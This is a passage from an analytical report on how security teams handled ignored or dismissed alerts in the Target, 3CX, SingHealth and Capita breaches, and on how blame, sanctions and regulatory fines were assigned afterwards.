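FireEye's system could delete malicious software automatically, but Target's security team had turned this function off. Finkle and Heavey credit this account to the Bloomberg report, which cited two people who had audited FireEye's role after the breach. With hindsight it looks like the worst decision in the case, because the function might have deleted the software that carried the card data out, with no decision needed from an analyst.

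Shook and Strand, two experts whom Reuters consulted, said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers also switched the function off because it was known for wrongly flagging harmless data, which could halt email and web traffic. Alahmadi and colleagues likewise write that most SOCs avoid automated decisions that might disrupt the business. In their survey, 18 of 20 practitioners agreed that automated systems can't handle the detection and first analysis of security events alone.

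Common practice is a reasonable defense for switching off automatic deletion, but a weaker one for what followed. An organization that switches it off has decided that people will deal with each alert instead, so it needs enough people with enough time to do that. The committee's staff wrote that Target could have either let the software delete what it found or followed up the alerts. It is unknown whether the Minneapolis SOC had the staff to follow them up. Knowing this would help to decide how much of the blame belongs to its analysts and how much to whoever set its budget.

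### Who answered for Target

The known consequences fell on executives. Beth Jacob, the chief information officer, resigned in March 2014. Gregg Steinhafel, the chief executive, had said that Target was reviewing its "people, processes and technology". He stepped down in May, when the company was also losing money on its expansion into Canada. None of the accounts names a Minneapolis analyst or reports that Target disciplined one. Target may still have disciplined someone, since companies rarely announce the disciplining of junior staff.

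Much of what went wrong had happened before any alert reached the SOC. The attackers got in with a password stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor. Investigators cited by the committee's staff said Fazio relied on a free antivirus program meant for consumers. A former Target manager said the company rarely required low-level contractors to log in with a second form of identification, such as a code sent to a phone. Once inside, the attackers moved from less sensitive parts of the network to the checkout terminals, which suggests Target had not separated the two properly. Visa had twice warned retailers that year about the type of software the attackers used. Target's security staff had also raised concerns about the payment system, though it is unclear whether anyone acted on them.

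In September 2013, two months before the break-in, an outside assessor certified that Target complied with the card industry's security standard. In March 2014, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and Trustwave, a security assessor that they said had failed to find the weaknesses in Target's systems. Trustwave replied that Target had not outsourced its data security to the firm. The banks soon withdrew the suit, so no court decided in that case whether an assessor shares the blame when a certified company is breached.

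Other banks sued Target alone. In December 2014 a federal judge in Minnesota let their negligence claim proceed, treating the allegation that Target had disabled a security feature as enough to support it. He was ruling only on whether the banks had a case to argue, and Target settled with them in 2015 before any trial. Most of FireEye's customers had apparently chosen the same setting, but it became a central part of the case against Target, the one customer that suffered a famous breach. Outcome bias may partly explain this, although the banks could fairly reply that other customers might have followed up their alerts.

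### Security products against a signed application

3CX makes software for phone calls over the internet and has more than 600,000 business customers, according to Help Net Security's *3CX customers targeted via trojanized desktop app* (2023). Attackers whom the security company CrowdStrike linked to North Korea broke into 3CX and inserted malicious code into its official desktop application, which customers then installed as an ordinary update. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an entry in a reference catalog of attacks, dates the start of the campaign to November 2022. Mandiant, the security firm that 3CX hired to investigate, traced the break-in to trading software that had also been tampered with and that a 3CX employee had installed on a personal computer.

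The infected versions carried 3CX's digital signatures, as Sophos' *Supply chain blunder puts 3CX telephone app users at risk* confirms. A signature proves that a program came from the company named on it and that nobody has altered it since signing. The attackers altered the program before 3CX signed it, so the signature was genuine but gave no protection.

Endpoint detection software, which flags or blocks suspicious behavior on individual computers, detected the problem anyway. SentinelOne (2023), which sells such a product, reported a spike in detections of the 3CX application from March 22. Its software stopped the infected installers from running and quarantined them by default. Customers with the default settings were therefore protected unless someone decided to override the product, whereas at Target the malicious software kept running unless someone acted.

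The detections were "behavioral", meaning that the product reacted to what the application did instead of recognizing a known malicious file. SentinelOne's summary doesn't make clear whether fixed rules or machine learning produced them. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) credits the company's own machine-learning module, which was trained on billions of samples and looks for unusual ways of loading code into memory. The article is marketing and appeared almost three years after the attack, but it is the clearest claim that people were overriding a machine-learning verdict.

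### How 3CX and its customers settled on "false positive"

Starting March 22, customers asked on 3CX's forum why their phone software had vanished from their computers. According to TechTarget, the forum's moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company. ReversingLabs, a malware analysis firm, also found forum posts in which a check on VirusTotal supported the conclusion that the alert was a false positive. VirusTotal is a website that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus programs.

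The chief executive, Nick Galea, had also seen one of the alerts that week. He told CyberScoop, in *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, that internet phone applications trigger such warnings "quite frequently" and that the company hadn't taken this one very seriously. 3CX uploaded the software to VirusTotal and, when none of its antivirus programs flagged it, investigated no further.

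Other security products besides SentinelOne also flagged the 3CX application. A post by the malware research group vx-underground, which Help Net Security reproduced, lists CrowdStrike, ESET and Palo Alto Networks, and says 3CX told customers these products were wrong. TechTarget adds Sophos. Each customer typically runs only one such product and so saw an alert from only one, but 3CX was better placed to notice that products from several companies were flagging the same application.

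On March 29, CrowdStrike publicly warned of malicious activity coming from the genuine, signed 3CX program. Customers could still download the infected installers from 3CX's website until that evening, according to Tenable's *3CX desktop app for Windows and macOS reportedly compromised in supply chain attack* (2023). The next day, 3CX's security chief, Pierre Jourdan, confirmed that the Windows application contained malicious code and advised customers to uninstall it. CrowdStrike's warning came seven days after the first reported alerts, and 3CX's confirmation came eight days after them.

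### The vendor's assurance

That week, a customer's analyst saw a security product flag 3CX's application as malicious while 3CX said the product was wrong. Siding with the maker is often sensible. 3CX knew what its program was supposed to do, and it had seen earlier false positives, which were evidence that this alert might be another.

A software maker's assurance tells customers something new only if the maker has checked something they can't. Customers could upload the file to VirusTotal themselves, but only 3CX could compare the program it had released with the one it had meant to release. TechTarget found it unclear whether 3CX's security team had looked into the reports before CrowdStrike published. Such an assurance is also least reliable when attackers have broken into the maker's systems, because the maker usually doesn't know it.

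The clean VirusTotal result was weaker evidence than it seemed. Most scanners there examine the file itself, while the products that raised the alarm were reacting to what the application did when it ran. New malicious code inside a signed application from a known company is likely to pass such a scan. As an invented example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the application is malicious, and that 99% of harmless programs and 90% of newly tampered ones pass the scan. A clean result then lowers the probability only to about 9%.

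The scan result also depends on which file 3CX uploaded, which Galea did not specify. Sophos described the attack as DLL sideloading, in which attackers put a malicious library (a separate file of code) where a genuine program expects a harmless one, and the program loads it. A scan of the main program alone would not have examined the malicious library.

Restoring the application and watching it for a few days would not have helped a customer either. The attackers had built the malicious code to wait seven days before contacting their servers, according to Huntress' *3CX VoIP software compromise supply chain threats*. A cautious administrator who reinstalled the application on March 22 and saw nothing odd over the weekend would have become more confident that the alert was false.

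Customers also had a practical reason to want the maker to be right. Palo Alto Networks quotes a customer whose call center could not make or receive calls for a day because Palo Alto's product had blocked the application. Leaving a harmless program blocked can therefore cost far more than the $200 of staff time used in the earlier formula. If a day without phones costs $20,000 (an invented figure) and a missed attack still costs $199,800, keeping the block is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack is above about 9%. On those figures, an analyst who put the chance at 5% would be right to restore the application.

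However, 3CX also offered a version of its software that ran in a web browser, and when it finally told customers to switch, it said this version did 95% of what the desktop application did. Customers could have kept the block and made calls in the browser until somebody explained the alert. If that inconvenience cost $1,000 instead of $20,000, the threshold would drop to about 0.5%, and the analyst with a 5% estimate should have left the application blocked.

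Overriding an endpoint product often means adding an exception, which makes the product ignore the flagged application from then on. One decision on one alert can therefore suppress later warnings about the same program, including correct ones. Palo Alto Networks claims that the organizations that overrode its product "learned painful lessons", but it doesn't name them or say how many there were or what they lost. According to its article, the company's own researchers had full access to the product's logs, and so much more information than an ordinary customer, but still took almost a day to work out what the product had detected.

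The assurance also shields the analyst from blame, since an analyst who overrides the product can point to the maker's public statement that the product's verdict was wrong. With the invented penalties from earlier, the assurance might cut the penalty for a missed attack after an override from 99 to 4. That would raise the analyst's threshold from 1% to 20%, even if the maker has checked nothing.

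### Was 3CX negligent?

There is little reason to blame the 3CX customers. They saw only one security product flag software they had used for years, and they were told on 3CX's own forum that the security product was at fault. Some customers rightly reported the alert, but the answer they got made them less likely to act on it. The accounts don't show how many customers restored the application or what any individual analyst was thinking.

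The case against 3CX is stronger, but it doesn't rest on the company's doubts about the first alert. In 3CX's experience such alerts were usually false, the scan was clean, and the company said it checked its code for malicious files before every release and had found nothing. Apple had also checked the Mac version and missed the malware. On March 22 a busy manager could reasonably have thought this was another false positive.

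That became harder to defend as the week went on. Reports kept arriving, and products from several companies were flagging the program's behavior, which a clean scan could not explain. Comparing the released files with the intended ones would have taken a developer a few hours, a small effort compared with the risk to hundreds of thousands of customers. Even a 1% chance that the alerts were real would have justified it. Galea later accepted that 3CX should have acted sooner, but also said that the attackers had "outsmarted" the company.

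The company's other explanations were less candid. According to ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*, Galea wrote on the forum that the problem had been reported to 3CX on the evening of March 29. That statement counts a report from CrowdStrike but leaves out a week of earlier reports from customers. Jourdan said that the problem seemed to come from a library bundled with the application. The developers of FFmpeg, the open-source video project whose name was on one of the infected files, replied that they publish only source code, that nobody had tampered with it, and that the vendor was responsible for any compromised library.

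3CX's leaders answered publicly for the week's delay. Galea gave interviews, and the company published an apology. None of the accounts reports that 3CX punished anyone, including its moderators and security team. The accounts also don't show what instructions the moderators had, and a moderator who had seen earlier alerts turn out to be false may have given the usual answer.

3CX's forum has since gained a section for these reports, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*. As of August 2026, 3CX invited customers to post any alert there and promised that its staff would escalate it to the company whose product raised it. This is an improvement on March 2023 because customers don't have to chase the security company themselves. But such a report can still go wrong. In an undated thread about an ESET alert on the desktop application, *False positive EDR System Alert*, 3CX's staff asked the customer's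 representative for the version number and for what ESET had said. They then marked the alert as a false positive because they had received no answer and no similar reports.

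## Fear of raising a false alarm: SingHealth in 2018

On June 11, 2018, IT administrators noticed unauthorized logins to servers that led to the patient database of SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics in Singapore. The administrators' senior management did not learn of them until July 9. In the meantime, attackers copied the names, addresses and other personal details of almost 1.5 million patients, and the medication records of about 159,000 of them. They repeatedly targeted the records of the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong.

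The warnings came mainly from staff, who noticed failed logins and odd database queries during their work. There was no machine-learning verdict to follow or override. But the manager who held back SingHealth's warnings had to give his reasons to an official inquiry, whereas nobody from Target's SOC has publicly explained why its alerts led to no action.

The government set up this Committee of Inquiry (COI) in July 2018. A retired judge chaired it, and the other members came from a security company, a healthcare company and the national trade union body, according to the information ministry's release page, MDDI's *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019). MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019) records that the committee heard 37 witnesses over 22 days of mostly public hearings. The committee's 454-page public report appeared on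 January 10, 2019. A law blog post, barnoldlaw's *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019), reproduces the report's executive summary, which sets out the chronology and the main findings.

### Who was supposed to report an attack

SingHealth owned the database. Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), the agency that ran the IT systems of Singapore's public healthcare operators, administered it and was responsible for its security and for reporting incidents. The two IHiS employees responsible for reporting SingHealth incidents were Ernest Tan, the Security Incident Response Manager, and the Cluster Information Security Officer. In Singapore, a "cluster" is a group of public hospitals and clinics. The next levels up were IHiS's senior management and, outside IHiS, the government's Cyber Security Agency (CSA).

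Benedict Tan, SingHealth's chief information officer at IHiS, testified that the agency had no written protocol for reporting cyberattacks (Daud, 2018, *SingHealth cyber attack COI*). He said staff should go straight to higher management, even with vague evidence, because speed mattered more than the chain of reporting. The committee found that the administrators had no incident reporting framework and did not know about the existing security policies or that such matters had to be reported to CSA.

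### Four weeks inside IHiS

The attackers entered SingHealth's network around August 23, 2017, most likely through phishing. By the middle of 2018 they controlled some of the Citrix servers, which hospital staff used to reach the database. Administrators first saw signs of the attack on June 11, then saw similar activity on June 12, 13 and 26.

On June 13 Benjamin Lee, an IHiS systems engineer, reported suspicious network activity to an internal chat group that included the response manager and the cluster officer. The response manager was on leave. He came back on June 18 but was "not concerned" and decided to wait for forensic analysis. The cluster officer raised no alarm either.

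The attackers obtained a login for the database on June 26 and began copying records unnoticed the next day. On July 4 an administrator spotted suspicious queries. He and his colleagues stopped them and blocked any more. Lee told the chat group that the attacker was already in the network and that they "really need to escalate into incident". Two days later the response manager wrote, "Once we escalate to management, there will be no day, no night." According to HCAMag's *SingHealth cyber-attack inquiry*, he declined to meet senior management on Saturday, July 7. He met them on July 9. The matter reached CSA, the health ministry and SingHealth's own management on July 10.

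The first of these delays probably did the most damage. Two weeks passed between Lee's message of June 13 and the first theft of records. The measures of July 4 kept the attackers out of the database from then on, so similar measures in June might have saved the records. The committee concluded that staff could have stopped the attackers before they got what they wanted if they had recognized the attack and acted on it. Escalating earlier might not have driven the attackers out of the network. They were active again on July 19, nine days after CSA became involved, and the activity ended only after SingHealth cut its computers off from the internet the next day.

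The copying of patients' data had stopped by the time the response manager sent his "no day, no night" message, so his decision not to report did not cause the theft, although HCAMag writes that it ultimately led to the compromise of the data. His silence in July was still a serious risk, because it left the hospital network without CSA's help for six days while an intruder was inside.

### What the manager was afraid of

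Most of the reasons he gave were about his workload. He told the committee that he had thought, "If I report the matter, what do I get?" He expected that more people would chase him for updates and that he would have to find more information for them. He also said he was too busy isolating and containing the attack to report it. His mother went into hospital on July 6, which added to the strain. The committee accepted that he had delayed because he expected management to put extra pressure on him and his team.

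Two of his other reasons concern training and unclear duties. He believed that he had to report only a proven, successful attack. That rule excluded the failed attempts of June, and by the time he had proof, the attackers would already be inside the database. He also thought that raising the alarm was a job for more senior people at IHiS. Lee's warning had reached the cluster officer too, who was also responsible for reporting it. The cluster officer did not understand the information, took no steps to understand it, and in the committee's view left the decision to the response manager.

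The evidence for fear of blame is weaker. The committee wrote that the reluctance to escalate "may have come from" a belief that a false alarm would not reflect well in the eyes of the organization. The response manager does not say in the published accounts of his testimony that he feared this himself. According to The Edge Singapore, his reporting officer said in a statement that the person who sounds the alarm "may look bad" if it proves false. A manager whose boss thinks this way has good reason to be cautious, so the remark is useful evidence about IHiS, but it doesn't establish what the response manager was thinking in June.

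Fear of raising a false alarm also explains silence only while the alarm might be false. In June it might have been, because an unauthorized login can turn out to be a colleague using the wrong account. After July 4 there was little doubt. The response manager's own test, proof of a successful attack, was nearly met that day, when Lee wrote that someone seemed to have got into the database. The remaining explanations for the silence in July are the workload and the manager's belief that reporting was someone else's job.

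An analyst who fears embarrassment hopes that the alarm is real, because a real attack would vindicate the decision to escalate. The response manager feared a real attack, because a false alarm might have led to a few days of questions, whereas a real attack meant that his team would be "working non-stop". Assuring him that nobody would mind a false alarm would not have eased his worry about the workload. Benedict Tan told the inquiry that management would have provided additional resources and that people would not have had to "go about it alone". That may be true, but a promise of support could have influenced the response manager only if he had known about it and believed it in June.

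Fear of looking foolish does not seem to have silenced junior staff, who repeatedly reported what they saw to their direct superiors. The Edge Singapore quotes the committee's regret that their initiative was "smothered by a blanket of middle management mistakes". Posting a mistaken suspicion in an informal chat group has few consequences, while declaring an incident to senior management ties a named person to the claim. If embarrassment did play a part at IHiS, it was probably in the decision to report to senior management.

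### Dismissals, fines and letters of commendation

The IHiS board appointed a three-person panel, chaired by one of its members, to recommend what should happen to the staff involved. The board announced its decision on January 14, 2019, four days after the public report came out. The health minister described the sanctions to Parliament the next day, in the Ministry of Health's *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019).

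| Who | Sanction | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Security Incident Response Manager | Dismissal | Misunderstood what to report and when, and stayed passive after repeated alerts from his staff |
| Leader of the Citrix server team | Dismissal | Managed the servers in a way that created unnecessary and significant risks |
| Cluster Information Security Officer | Demotion and a new role | Misunderstood what an incident was and did not follow reporting procedures |
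| Two middle managers | Financial penalty | Supervised the two dismissed employees |
| IHiS's chief executive and four other senior managers | Larger financial penalty | Shared responsibility as the agency's leaders |
| SingHealth's senior leaders, including its group chief executive | Financial penalty, which they volunteered for | SingHealth's responsibility as owner of the database |

Only one of the two dismissals was for failing to escalate. The Citrix team leader was dismissed over the upkeep of the servers, although the board found both men negligent and "non-compliant of orders". One of the two middle managers was presumably the reporting officer who had said that whoever sounds the alarm may look bad. If so, he was penalized for being the response manager's supervisor, and the minister did not mention the remark.

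Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, also fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000 for failing to make reasonable security arrangements (*Breach of the Protection Obligation by SingHealth and IHiS*, 2019). These were the largest penalties it had imposed up to then. SingHealth's fine shows that an organization remains responsible for its security after handing it to another. According to The Edge Singapore, the regulator found that SingHealth's staff relied too heavily on IHiS and had not grasped the significance of what IHiS told them.

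The board gave letters of commendation to three IHiS employees, one each from the database team, the team that supported the medical records software and the security management team. The minister praised their persistence in getting "to the bottom of things".

### Was it right to dismiss the response manager?

There is a good case for punishing him. Reporting incidents was his job, and he failed to do it after several warnings from staff who had less authority and, in some cases, no security role. The government's response to the report refers to "clear signs of an ongoing attack". The case against him doesn't depend on hindsight, because on July 4 he had a message saying that an attack was in progress, and that was reason enough to report it. The board also punished the chief executive and his senior colleagues, not only the people nearest the mistake.

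The case is weaker for June. The committee's first finding was that IHiS staff, including senior managers, lacked the training and resources to appreciate what they were seeing. In the minister's words, the response manager "persistently held a mistaken understanding" of what an incident was, so nobody at IHiS had corrected it for some time. The committee also recommended that IHiS appoint a "competent and qualified" response manager. If the existing manager was not competent, the people who appointed him share the fault. The finding that the cluster officer broke reporting procedures is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that IHiS had no written protocol, unless the procedures were unwritten or applied only to security staff.

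The panel asked whether each employee had acted in line with his responsibilities and whether his action or inaction had contributed to the outcome. The second question introduces outcome bias, and it is awkward to apply to the response manager, whose worst conduct came after the worst harm. His silence in June may have led to 1.5 million patients losing their privacy, but he seems mostly to have misunderstood his job. By July he knew enough to report and kept quiet to avoid the work, but the records had already been taken. The minister was relying on the harm done in June when he said that the dismissed men's behavior had contributed to the "unprecedented scale" of the incident.

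Punishing silence could still change behavior, even though it doesn't make a false alarm less embarrassing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the embarrassment of a false alarm does a manager 10 units of harm, and that hiding a real attack also does him 10. He escalates only when he thinks an attack more likely than not. If he faces dismissal for hiding one, a harm of 90, he escalates when he thinks the chance of an attack is above 10%. Now add the response manager's own worry, the extra work that follows a real incident, as a harm of 100. He never escalates, even when he is certain, because reporting a real attack is worse for him than hiding it. If his employer provides enough extra staff to cut that harm to 20, he escalates above 12.5%. The threat of dismissal therefore works best on people who fear embarrassment, and may fail on those who fear the extra work unless they also get help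 with it.

Heavier penalties also give people a reason to avoid finding out about problems. A manager who has read a warning can be dismissed for ignoring it, so it may feel safer not to ask what the warning means. The cluster officer behaved roughly this way. The commendations don't solve this problem, since they went to people whose suspicions proved right. An employee who raised a false alarm, like the one the reporting officer described, would not have learned from them how IHiS would treat him.

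The sanctions may also have made the next inquiry harder. Techgoondu's *Hackers got to SingHealth through a series of slip-ups, vulnerabilities, COI told* (2018) reports that the Solicitor-General said the committee's focus was not to find fault. The response manager then gave an unusually frank account of his motives, and lost his job within three months. The board may well have dismissed him whatever he said, but future witnesses will notice that he lost his job after speaking frankly, and may say less. This is one argument for blameless review.

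*SingHealth Cyber Attack* (2019), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, puts less weight on individuals and interprets the committee's report as evidence of a "culture of complacency" at both organizations. A poor culture doesn't excuse the manager's silence in July, but it means that replacing him would not have been enough.

### Making an attempted attack reportable

Of the committee's 16 recommendations, the most relevant to the failure to report in June is that IHiS's response plan must define an attempt to compromise a system as a reportable incident. This removes the manager's reason for waiting for proof. It should also make reporting less embarrassing, because an administrator who reports failed database logins has correctly reported an attempt even if the attacker never gets in. Under the old understanding, the same report could have looked like a false alarm.

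Following the rule literally would overwhelm whoever receives the reports. At NCSA, the Illinois research center, failed attacks set off nearly four million alerts in under two years. The committee asked for the plan to include a wide range of examples and their signs. Whether the rule is workable depends largely on how well these distinguish an intruder trying passwords on a patient database from the routine scanning that every network receives. The committee also wanted IHiS to test its response plans regularly and decide in advance how staff communicate during an incident, which might keep the next warning from being left in a chat group.

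The Ministry of Health reported that by January 2019 IHiS had introduced clearer reporting channels and escalation criteria. IHiS also planned to train its incident response staff with realistic simulations and to create a Cyber Defence Group, led at deputy chief executive level, to oversee incident reporting. The cluster officer's post moved up to report directly to the cluster's management. These changes address unclear duties and poor training. The new group might also relieve a response manager who dreads the work, if its staff take on some of it.

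Since August 31, 2018, the Cybersecurity Act has required owners of critical systems to report incidents to CSA within set times. A deadline makes it harder for a manager to delay reporting an incident he has recognized, as happened in July, but it does little when he fails to recognize one, as happened in June.

On the day the committee reported, SingHealth (2019) announced that it had reinforced a culture in which every member of staff "is empowered to identify and report cybersecurity threats". This was SingHealth's own description, and it came too early to show any effect. A better test would be how many false alarms staff now report, and how long each report takes to reach someone who can act on it. If staff have stopped worrying about false alarms, the number they report should have gone up.

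## An alert left for 58 hours: Capita and the UK regulator

In March 2023 a high-priority alert reached the SOC of Capita, the British outsourcing company, and nobody acted on it for 58 hours. Attackers went on to steal the personal records of more than six million people. Nobody at Capita had closed the alert or overridden the tool's verdict, whereas Target's staff had evaluated their warning and 3CX had dismissed its warnings as false positives.

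The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million for security failures that included this delay. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), issued on October 15 by the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, includes the SOC's performance figures, which nobody has published for Target. The alert came from Trellix, an endpoint detection product, but Edwards doesn't specify whether machine learning or a fixed rule produced it.

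### From one laptop to the whole network

| Time in March 2023 | Attack and alerts | Capita's response |
|---|---|---|
| March 22, 07:52 | An employee's computer downloads a malicious file, probably without the employee noticing | None |
| March 22, 08:00 | Trellix raises a high-priority alert | Automated action only, by Capita's later account |
| March 22, about 08:50 | A further notice tells the SOC that it has missed its response target | None |
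| March 22, 12:21 | The attacker logs in with a domain administrator account, which has sweeping powers over the network | None |
| March 23, 13:06 | Trellix detects malware extracting passwords from browsers on the same computer | None |
| March 24, 18:07 | | The SOC quarantines the computer and changes the user's password |
| March 24–28 | The attacker explores the network and spreads through it | On March 28 Capita takes three suspicious machines offline |
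| March 29, 09:22 | | Capita declares a major incident |
| March 29, 17:26 | The attacker starts copying out about 975 gigabytes of data | |
| March 31, 00:22–06:07 | The attacker deploys ransomware, which encrypts files, and resets the passwords of 59,359 accounts | Capita reports the attack to the ICO that evening |

Unlike Target's alert, which had an uninformative name, Capita's was in plain English. It included phrases such as "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation", and identified the computer and the procedure to follow. Any analyst who opened it should have seen that it mattered. Edwards doesn't report whether anyone opened it before March 24.

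Capita told the ICO that it escalated the alert because Trellix had detected password theft. But the quarantine came 29 hours after that detection, and by then the attacker had held an administrator account for more than two days, so isolating the first computer could no longer remove the attacker from the network. Under the SOC's procedure, analysts were also supposed to find out how far an attack had spread, but Edwards could not establish whether they had done so. The first theft of data came nearly five days after the quarantine, so Capita had another chance to stop the attack despite its late start.

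### A target the SOC usually missed

Capita graded alerts from P1, the most urgent, to P4. This one was a P2, and the SOC's target was to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within one hour. From November 2022 to March 2023, its monthly results were 26.4%, 23.1%, 19.3%, 28.6% and 24.8%. A P2 alert that arrived on March 22 therefore had about a one-in-four chance of a response within the hour. The published figures don't show how long late responses usually took, so a delay of 58 hours may have been exceptional.

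The SOC often had only one analyst on shift. Edwards considered three typical for a company of Capita's size, depending on how developed its SOC was, and cited industry studies that suggest three to five for about 200 alerts a day. The ICO redacted Capita's alert numbers, but handling 200 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take 33 hours, more than the 24 provided by having one analyst on duty around the clock.

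Capita said that its SOC had been dealing with far more alerts than normal. In the first three weeks of March, the daily average was indeed 22.2% higher than in the previous six months, and the number of P2 alerts had doubled. Edwards replied that the SOC had done even worse in December and January, when it had fewer alerts to handle. That makes it hard to blame the delay on a sudden surge. But if the share answered on time stayed at around a quarter while P2 alerts doubled, the analysts were probably answering about twice as many within the hour as before, which gives no reason to think they were idle.

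Edwards also questioned the alert's priority. The malicious file had downloaded QakBot, which steals passwords, and Cobalt Strike, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Attackers often use both before deploying ransomware. Edwards thought a correctly configured product would have raised the alert to P1 once it detected them. Capita said it had not connected the file with QakBot when Trellix first detected it.

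Giving the alert a higher priority might not have helped much. Capita had no P1 alerts open at the time, so nothing more urgent was ahead of this one. Capita also missed its targets at every priority level throughout the six months before the attack and the six months after.

### Capita's defense

Capita denied that it had done nothing for 58 hours. In June 2025 it told the ICO that Trellix had stopped the malicious process immediately. It said the SOC could not take the laptop off the network at once, so it had raised a ticket for its removal. Edwards noted that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned any automatic action and that the incident log didn't clearly support the claim. Even if Trellix did stop the process, it had already run long enough to download QakBot and Cobalt Strike, and disconnecting the laptop still required a person.

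If Capita's account is right, some of the fault may lie with whoever should have acted on the ticket rather than with the SOC. That could matter a great deal to an analyst facing dismissal, but it made little difference to the ICO's case because Capita was responsible for both steps.

Capita also objected to being judged by the one-hour target. It was an internal target that no regulation or contract required, and Capita said it was deliberately high to make the SOC improve. Edwards answered that he had to assess whether Capita's security measures were adequate, including how it applied them. He also looked at the targets that 16 other SOC providers advertised for similar alerts. These ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over an hour, so Capita's target was not unusually demanding.

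This comparison shows only that Capita's target was normal. Edwards did not establish how often the other 16 providers met their targets, and if they also missed them most of the time, Capita's SOC was less unusual than it looks. The timing of the attack is better evidence. The attacker logged in as an administrator four hours and 21 minutes after the alert, so a SOC that met even the slowest of the 16 targets could have quarantined the laptop about 20 minutes before that. Edwards found that a response within one hour, or at most four, would more likely than not have contained the attack and prevented the theft.

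### Management figures as evidence

The response times that Capita collected so managers could follow the SOC's progress became some of the strongest evidence against the company. Edwards used them to reject the explanation that March had been exceptional, and to find that Capita had been failing to respond properly to alerts since at least September 1, 2022. He also cited the missed targets when deciding how serious the breach was, which affected the size of the fine.

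The figures also helped to show negligence, because senior managers knew about them. In September 2022 someone at Capita proposed investing in the SOC, and the company approved the proposal in January 2023, two months before the attack. Edwards wrote that Capita appeared "content to absorb the risk". This seems harsh on managers who had just agreed to pay for improvements, but approval took about four months, during which the SOC was answering most P2 alerts late, often with one analyst on duty.

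A company would gain little protection by no longer measuring its SOC's performance or by choosing a target that it can't miss. UK data protection law requires organizations to test and evaluate their security regularly, so a lack of figures could count against them too. Edwards added that Capita's senior managers ought to have known about the SOC's performance even if they had not. A one-day target would also have looked very lax beside those of the 16 other providers.

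As with closure targets, an analyst could presumably have met the one-hour target by clicking "false positive" at 08:30, and the attacker would have been just as free to continue.

### Why the companies were liable and the analysts were not

Article 32 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) requires controllers and processors to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep personal data secure. Article 5(1)(f) also makes security a basic principle that controllers must follow. A controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on a controller's behalf. An analyst employed by one of them is not a controller or processor. In Edwards's view, Capita needed people and procedures to respond to alerts in a reasonable time, as well as software to raise them, to meet its security duty.

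Edwards therefore didn't have to decide which analyst was at fault, and he named none. Identifying one would have been difficult anyway, because the alert was open during eight shifts if each lasted eight hours. One analyst's lapse could explain a missed hour but hardly a delay of more than two days. IHiS's board dismissed its incident response manager, but the ICO's notice doesn't show whether Capita disciplined anyone. Any analyst Capita did try to discipline could have cited the same response figures and staffing levels in defense.

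The ICO fined Capita plc, the parent company, as a controller, and Capita Pension Solutions Limited (CPSL) as a processor. The attackers had taken data on 213,887 people from Capita plc and on 5,741,544 from CPSL, which administered pensions for more than 600 schemes. Capita plc set the security standards for the whole group, and Edwards considered it mainly responsible. But CPSL, like SingHealth, remained responsible for security that another organization ran. It had its own legal duty, and Edwards held that it should have known what the law required even if nobody had told it about the SOC's staffing.

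Capita called this approach unfair. It argued that fining two companies for the same failings punished the group twice. It also argued that the ICO had spared Capita Resourcing Limited, which the group had since sold and which had lost almost twice as many controller records as Capita plc. Edwards replied that fining every affected company would be disproportionate. He chose Capita plc because it was responsible for the group's security, and CPSL because of the number of people affected. He acknowledged the risk of double punishment and took it into account when he reduced the fines.

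### From £45 million to £14 million

In April 2025 the ICO proposed fines of £25 million for Capita plc and £20 million for CPSL. In the final decision, Edwards started from the companies' legal maximums and adjusted for the seriousness of the breach and for mitigating and aggravating factors, which gave a total of £58.1 million. He then cut both fines by about 65%, to a total of £20.3 million. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, he did this because the two companies belonged to one group and because Capita had limited finances and had admitted liability. Capita then agreed to settle and not to appeal, which reduced the total to £14 million.

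The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) also mentions Capita's support for victims, its contact with other regulators and its security improvements after the attack. In the penalty notice, Edwards gave credit for the support and the contact with regulators but treated the security improvements as neutral. None of the reductions was based on a finding that the 58-hour delay was less serious than the ICO had first thought.

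The £14 million fine also covers a second failure, and Edwards didn't divide the amount between the two. Capita had not properly restricted what its administrator accounts could do, which let the attacker move through the network. Three security tests in the eight months before the attack had found the same weakness in other parts of the business. Capita fixed one of those cases on March 22, the day the attacker broke in.

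By March 2024 Capita had more than twice as many SOC analysts as in December 2022. Edwards took this increase as evidence that the company could have afforded the extra analysts sooner. Staffing also improved slowly, and shifts with a single analyst remained common until November 2023, eight months after the attack.

Even the reduced fine of £14 million is large compared with the cost of better staffing. Keeping two more analysts on duty at all times would require about ten extra employees. If each cost £60,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the fine would cover them for 23 years. A company that expects a fine on this scale has a strong reason to hire, if it also thinks an attack is likely enough.

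### Claims by the people affected

Capita also faces claims for compensation. In February 2026 the High Court refused to strike out *Spurgeon & Others v Capita Plc*. A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026) puts the number of claimants at nearly 4,000, while Computer Weekly's *Scottish residents granted permission for group action against Capita* gives 8,000. Capita had argued that the claims were tainted beyond repair because the claimants' solicitors had used a questionnaire with leading questions about distress. The judge, Master Dagnall, called part of that argument "entirely speculative".

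Later in 2026 a Scottish judge allowed people living in Scotland to bring a group action as well, according to Computer Weekly. Both rulings concern whether the claims may go ahead, not whether Capita must compensate anyone for leaving the alert unanswered.

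## False alarms that were escalated: Burlington Electric in 2016 and the Democratic National Committee in 2018

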